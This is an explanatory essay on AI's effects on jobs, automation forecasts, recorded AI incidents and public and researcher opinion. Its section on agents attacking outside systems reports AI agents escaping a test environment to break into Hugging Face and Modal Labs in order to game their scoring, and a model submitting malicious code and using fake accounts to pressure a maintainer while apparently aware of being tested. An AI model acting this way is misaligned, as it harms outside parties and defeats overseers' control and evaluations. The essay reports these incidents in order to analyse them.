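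### Splitting jobs into tasks

People with the same job title can do very different work. Here are two invented bookkeeping clerks who each work 40 hours a week:

| Task | Can software do it? | Clerk at a large company | Clerk at a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | Yes | 22 hours | 14 hours |
| Matching payments to bank statements | Yes | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| Chasing late payers by phone | No | 2 hours | 8 hours |
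| Explaining the accounts to the owner | No | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Share of hours that software can do | | 90% | 60% |

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, which puts both clerks at high risk. If we instead measure the share of each clerk's hours that could be automated and keep the 70% cut-off, only the first clerk is at high risk.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) applied this idea to a survey that asks workers in many countries what they do in their jobs. It estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with people's tasks, then calculated a new probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a probability of automation above 70%, and the average share across 21 countries was also 9%. In Germany, the share was 12% by this method, while other researchers had got 59% by applying the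 American occupation figures to the German workforce.

The main reason, according to Arntz and colleagues, is that people in occupations predicted to be automated spend a lot of time with other people. Only 24% of American bookkeeping clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For shop salespeople, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 92% probability of automation, the figure is 4%.

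Some of the drop from 47% to 9% probably comes from the statistical method, though. The survey recorded only broad groups of occupations, and estimates made from coarse data tend to bunch in the middle. Suppose half the people in a group have a true automation probability of 95%, the other half have 15%, and their survey answers can't be used to tell them apart. The best estimate for everyone is then 55%, so the share at high risk falls from half to zero even though no one's job has become safer.

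Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018) used finer occupational groups and stayed closer to Frey and Osborne's list of obstacles to automation. It estimated that 14% of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk, equivalent to over 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another third of jobs faced significant change, according to Broecke, writing for the OECD. The high-risk figure for the United States was 10%, according to Hyee, also writing for the OECD.

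Nedelkoska and Quintini argued that their study was more realistic because it used 4,656 individual observations, compared with 70 data points in the 2013 study, GeekWire reported. The larger sample gives a better picture of what workers do. But the newer estimates still rely on judgements from the same Oxford workshop about what machines can do, so they are less independent of the 2013 estimate than they look.

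A low figure can also be too reassuring. The clerk at the small company isn't at "high risk", yet software could do 24 hours of that clerk's weekly work. At a company with five such clerks, that would leave 80 hours of work, enough for two people. The other three could lose their jobs even though the occupation hasn't been automated.

### Experts and the public

Seventy labels from one workshop are weak evidence, so in early 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked hundreds of people to label the same 70 occupations. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* compares the answers of AI and robotics researchers with those of readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Walsh also asked respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), using Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition.

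| Group | Occupations at risk within two decades (median, out of 70) | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 33 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 37 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' median of 37 matches the number of occupations the Oxford group had labelled automatable. This may not be a coincidence, because the readers found the survey through an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's work, along with an AI program's recent victory over top poker players.

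Walsh concluded that society might have more time than the public feared, and that the public's expectations of AI might need dampening. That looks doubtful now, because the readers' date for HLMI was more than twenty years earlier than the experts', and most forecasts since then have moved towards it. The job predictions run to 2037, so it's too early to say which group was right about those.

### Exposure to language models

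After ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne's list of obstacles to automation seemed dated. They had expected work that needs creativity or social skill to be safe for decades, and noted that chat programs still couldn't pass for human in a short typed conversation. Within ten years, language models could write, program and hold a conversation, though robots still had trouble with physical tasks such as laundry.

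*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by OpenAI, scored occupations again, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted tasks into three groups: those where a chatbot alone was enough, those that needed extra software built on a language model, and those where neither helped enough.

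Measured exposure depends heavily on how one counts the middle group, the tasks that only further software would speed up. In an invented occupation with ten equally important tasks, a chatbot speeds up two, further software would speed up four, and the other four don't change. The occupation's exposure is 20% if only chatbots count and 60% if future software counts fully. The main measure gives the middle group half weight, so exposure is 40%.

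By that measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. When the human raters considered only the language models that existed then, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed. With all the extra tools, the figure rose to as much as 49%. Eloundou and colleagues didn't predict when anyone would build or adopt the tools, or distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

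Frey and Osborne found the highest risk in low-paid jobs that need little education, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rises with pay and is higher in jobs that rely on writing and programming. A government following Frey and Osborne's 2013 advice would have told drivers and cashiers to retrain for creative work, but some of that work was among the first that language models were used for.

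Exposure scores also go out of date. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies still use the 2023 scores, although the models behind them are obsolete. When another team had three newer models apply the same scoring rules, average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and scores varied most for supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. A further team found that different researchers' scores are only weakly correlated, some of them negatively, so the choice of score can determine which workers a study calls vulnerable.

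### What happened to the risky jobs

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) is the best follow-up to the early estimates. It compares the OECD's task-based risk scores for 2012 with employment in 21 countries up to 2019. Total employment rose in every country. Employment grew by 6% in jobs at high risk of automation and by 18% in jobs at low risk, so high-risk employment fell by about 10% relative to low-risk employment (1.06/1.18 ≈ 0.90).

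The scores therefore predicted quite well which jobs would do worse, but they did badly as a warning of mass unemployment. Countries with higher automation risk in 2012 even had faster job growth afterwards, according to the OECD's policy brief of the same name. Marrison reports that clerks, skilled farm workers, and metal and machinery workers had some of the worst results. Employment of information technology professionals grew by 51%.

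Companies may also have moved clerical jobs abroad, so slower job growth does not prove that automation replaced workers. Less-educated workers held more of the risky jobs, but their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other workers. Georgieff and Milanez attribute this largely to a decline in the number of less-educated workers, and such a decline can mask job losses in the employment rate. The study also ends before language models became useful for office work.

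Frey and Osborne reconsidered their conclusions a decade after the first paper, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that AI could now handle many social tasks online, but thought that face-to-face contact would keep its value and that robots would still struggle in messy surroundings. They also expected AI to help less skilled people do work that had once needed a specialist, which would increase competition and lower pay without eliminating the job. Uber's navigation app had a similar effect when it let new drivers compete with experienced taxi drivers. If they are right, job counts will miss much of the harm to workers, and researchers should track wages too.

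They still doubted that AI could be truly original. Of their claims, this one has held up worst, at least in mathematics. Their 2013 paper used mathematicians as an example of people protected by creativity, and AI has since helped to prove new mathematical results.

### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

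Hospitals still want more radiologists. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average pay had risen to $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Lohr (2025), in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic had grown by 55% since Hinton's prediction. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

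Hinton was right that software would become good at reading scans, and hospitals can buy hundreds of approved programs. But he mistakenly treated reading scans as the whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on tasks like talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By the bottleneck formula, a program that read every scan instantly would let a radiologist do about 1.6 times as much work (1/0.64). If cheaper, faster scans then led doctors to order 60% more of them, hospitals would need about as many radiologists as before.

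This is only one occupation, and it has unusually strong protections against automation that a job like junior copywriting lacks. Regulators must approve the software, insurers may refuse to pay for a diagnosis no doctor has checked, and a missed tumour can kill someone.

### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He was warning about what could happen and gave no probability, so he wouldn't strictly be wrong if neither happened by 2030. Unlike Frey and Osborne, though, he gave both numbers and a deadline.

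The two numbers don't fit together well. As a rough guess, 10 million Americans hold entry-level office jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, unemployment would rise by about 3 percentage points, from around 4% in 2025 to 7%. To reach 10%, the losses would have to spread to experienced staff or to other kinds of work.

The strongest evidence for his view came three months later. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

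Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, so a general slump at one employer can't explain the decline they found. The result also held when they left out technology companies. But critics pointed out that the decline began around the time ChatGPT was released, when few companies could have reorganised anything around it. Interest rates were rising fast in 2022, and employers had hired heavily during the pandemic. If both hit junior office staff harder than others in the same company, their effects would look like effects of AI in this comparison.

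Broader studies found much smaller effects. In October 2025, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab reported no clear disruption in the US labour market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys on chatbot use to official records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Lund and colleagues note that the Danish study covers only occupations that match the American categories well.

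These results can all be true. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by less than 0.3%, which is easy to miss. The Danish study mostly measured outcomes for people who already had jobs, so it could miss cuts in junior staff that companies make by no longer hiring them.

According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee (2025) did find a large effect in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. A 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the other studies, because an occupation 40 points more exposed than another would have lost at least 22 points, a drop that the Budget Lab should have noticed.

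A 13% fall is also well short of the half that Amodei warned of. If the decline continued in a straight line from late 2022, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and only in the most exposed occupations. The decline would have to accelerate for his warning to come true. That is plausible, since AI in 2026 is far better than it was in 2025, but the published payroll results end too early to show the effect of the newest models.

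### How much paid work AI can finish

Employers have less reason to cut many jobs if AI can't yet do office work on its own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it can, using projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compared the AI's version with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

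When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5 completed about 38 of 240 projects, compared with six for the best agent less than a year earlier. With so few projects, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

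Part of the gain comes from a better setup. The testers raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI that criticises the work before submission. The result is just as relevant to jobs, because even $150 is less than the $200 that a typical project cost a client. Models released since July would probably score higher.

The index gives an AI no credit for doing 90% of an animation, though an employer might happily pay someone to finish it. But it is generous in other ways, because the projects come with a clear brief and, as Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains, exclude work that involves dealing with clients directly, such as tutoring or customer service. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue for similar reasons that even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession.

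The Center for AI Safety also found that projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Every model failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, while models did some long coding or digital art projects in minutes. This makes METR's time horizons less useful for forecasting which jobs will be automated first. The horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, which works for software but fails across this wider mix of work.

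Clients still hire freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing site Upwork, found that demand was shifting from some kinds of work to others, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and jobs, and the larger budgets do little to help freelancers whose clients now use a chatbot instead.

### Who uses AI, and what it has done to output

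Many people now use AI at work, but few use it every day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. The daily figure is a better guide to whether jobs are changing, because the 53% includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

Companies report less AI use than their employees do. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. This figure and Gallup's can both be right, because Gallup counts people and the Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small.

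National productivity has not surged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. If AI were already replacing large numbers of office workers, companies should be producing as much with fewer hours, and that growth rate should be rising.

However, it would miss a moderate effect. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each got 10% more done, total output per hour would rise by 1.6%. Spread over three years, that gain would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. This growth rate often moves by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

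### How soon each measure would show a change

Someone who wants early warning of job losses has to accept weaker evidence.

| Measure | What it can detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Tasks that AI might speed up | Before anyone adopts it |
| Remote Labor Index | Whether AI can finish a whole paid project | Weeks after a model's release |
| Gallup and Census surveys | Who uses AI, but not how much work it does | A few months |
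| Payroll records | Falling employment in one age group and occupation | A few months, but the cause may take years to establish |
| Household surveys | Large rises in unemployment | Months for a big change, years for a small one |
| Productivity figures | More output from the same hours across the economy | Probably several years |

Payroll records are the most useful for testing Amodei's warning because they cover so many people. If a household survey reaches 800 young workers in exposed jobs, chance alone can easily move the difference between two such surveys by 10%, enough to hide most of the fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. With 100,000 workers in payroll data, that margin is less than 1%.

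To work out whether AI is reducing junior hiring, researchers would need to know when each employer started using AI and compare its hiring with that of similar employers that started later. If junior hiring drops after each company adopts AI, whether in 2024 or 2026, interest rates become a poor explanation. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI and has access to employment records, so it is better placed than most to do this before 2030.

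## What recorded AI failures and studies of public attention show

People who want to prioritize near-term failures say that AI is already hurting people, and that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from those harms. Researchers have collected evidence on both claims. The first is easy to confirm, but it's hard to measure how much harm AI does or whether it is becoming less safe.

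### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors decide whether AI was involved enough in each submitted case for it to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second collection, which uses software to gather news reports in many languages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives recent totals for both.

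| Collection | Who selects the cases | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Software | 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month |

The OECD's software found more incidents in one month than the editors recorded in all of 2025. At 326 a month, it would find about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the editors' total. The editors keep better records, but they work slowly, and their collection is skewed towards English-language media and incidents that got a lot of attention. They also keep adding cases to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the figure for 2025 will probably change.

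Many of the cases aren't malfunctions. Our World in Data's examples are a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons that use AI to monitor inmates' phone calls. In both, the AI may have done exactly what its users wanted. A count also gives every case the same weight, so a death and a hiring program that unfairly rejects 100,000 people each count as one incident. Stanford HAI found little detailed data linking AI systems to particular problems such as unfairness or loss of privacy, which makes it hard to tell which harms are growing fastest.

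The editors' total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. That doesn't mean AI failed more often each time someone used it, because

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures that get reported

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and reported the same share of failures, a 55% rise in recorded failures would mean that failures per use fell by about 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78). If the reported share had also risen by half because journalists became more interested, failures per use would have fallen by almost half. The figures for use and reporting are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Aviation authorities can calculate accidents per million flights because airlines record every flight, but AI companies don't publish anything comparable.

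Total harm still matters when deciding how much to spend on the problem. If the risk of harm per use falls by a fifth but people use AI twice as much, more people will be hurt.

### A death and an arrest

Individual investigations are better evidence than the totals because they show what went wrong. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour, and could have stopped within about 30 metres.

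The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements each time. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a delay meant to prevent needless emergency stops kept it from braking for another second. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system Volvo had installed.

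The safety driver was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which suspended its tests and in 2020 sold its self-driving business.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, in front of his wife and daughters. Face recognition software had matched a poor image from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photos. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he did not commit. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

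Even very accurate software can cause this kind of mistake. If it wrongly matches one stranger in a million and the police search 10 million photos, they should expect about ten wrong matches, whether or not the thief is in the collection.

Both systems were narrow, and in both cases a person should have caught the error, so keeping a human in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Specific remedies were more useful, such as leaving the emergency brakes on and requiring independent evidence before an arrest, and people could think of these without a forecast of superintelligence.

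### Agents that attacked outside systems

The incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also attacked the cloud computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which describes the attack as an effort to score higher on the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that no human directed the individual steps.

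Sam Altman said one security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused parts of its model development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The same month, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says no harm resulted. Agents run by Anthropic and Meta have also intruded on other organisations' systems, according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

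These can reasonably be called near-term failures, because the systems already existed, the Hugging Face attack hit a real company, and people had made decisions that let the agents get out. The UK institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, much as Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If that is right, the remedies are familiar, such as better isolation, closer monitoring and making companies pay for the damage.

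The case for seeing an early form of the long-term problem here depends on why the agents acted as they did. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, but a failure to recognise harm doesn't seem to explain Mythos 5's attacks. When the UK institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When it was asked separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their responses also stated more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

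OpenAI's agents broke into another company just to get information about a test. This resembles the argument by Omohundro and Bostrom that a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks later agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", Axios reported.

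The incidents were near-term failures, because systems that companies were already running attacked outsiders. They are also fairly strong evidence for one part of the long-term argument, that capable agents will break rules to reach a goal. They provide much less evidence about the other part, that people would be unable to stop such a system, because OpenAI could still pause its own development afterwards.

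The two incidents are also a reason not to concentrate on narrow systems, such as software that reads X-rays. Such software can't break into another company on its own, and a regulator who inspected only narrow systems would have missed both incidents.

### Whether stories of catastrophe crowd out present harms

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms is causal, so experiments can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

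Participants read five short news items about AI catastrophes, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. (Only the third experiment asked for all three.) These are the effects of reading about catastrophe, compared with reading nothing:

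| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the last three rows are positive, whereas they would be negative if reading about extinction distracted people from present harms. People rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

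The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and that many tests would be expected to produce three or four "significant" results by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, whose results imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction is small.

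The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Bender and other critics worry at least as much about what companies, ministers and foundations do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since voters can worry about wrongful arrests as much as ever while a government moves its only AI team from working on police software to working on extinction risk.

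Nobody seems to have tested that properly, and it would be hard to do, because attention to catastrophe rose along with everything else to do with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment boom and the warnings. A better test would compare budgets and staff over time at agencies that took on extinction risk with those at similar agencies that didn't.

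American opinion in 2026 fits the experiments. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so most adults must want the government to do both.

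### What AI researchers worry about

Researchers answer differently when asked to rate a list of dangers than when asked to name the worst one. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. According to DailyAI, 86% were concerned about deepfakes, the highest share for any scenario, and more than 70% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion and about engineered weapons. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

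Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A University College London survey avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues) reported the results in March 2026, but the 4,260 researchers had answered in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack.

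| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure, and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology". The figure is so low partly because they sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment were separate categories that together make up as much as 12% of answers, more than any single category in the table. Combining categories also supports their conclusion, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. Most researchers named a problem closer to the present, but the 3% figure understates how many were thinking about loss of control.

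The result is also compatible with ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A homeowner might name a leaking roof as the biggest worry and still buy fire insurance. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what was at the top of people's minds, so their result doesn't show how much those people would spend on preventing a catastrophe.

Only 7.6% of the researchers contacted replied, about half the rate of the 2023 ESPAI, and nobody was paid. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as a concern (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). People's worries evidently depend a good deal on how advanced they expect AI to become.

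Specialists in AI risk are more alarmed. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study in which 272 of them judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. According to MIT Sloan, they put catastrophic risks far above the levels people normally tolerate. Like people at AGI conferences, they chose to work on the subject, so they aren't a representative sample.

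By November 2026 the concern had spread further. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is striking because their careers depend on the field, although "slowing" could mean anything from a few weeks of extra testing to an international treaty.

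People's answers to polls about AI depend heavily on the options they are given. In September, a CBS News/YouGov poll found that 55% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. About a week later, the figure was 77% in a Quinnipiac University poll, Hendrix reports. Quinnipiac had offered a slowdown or a stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to agree to than one with no stated purpose or end. Much of the public's unease also predates the summer's incidents. In January, six months before the attack on Hugging Face, 59% of registered voters said in a Fox News poll that the use of AI was moving too quickly.
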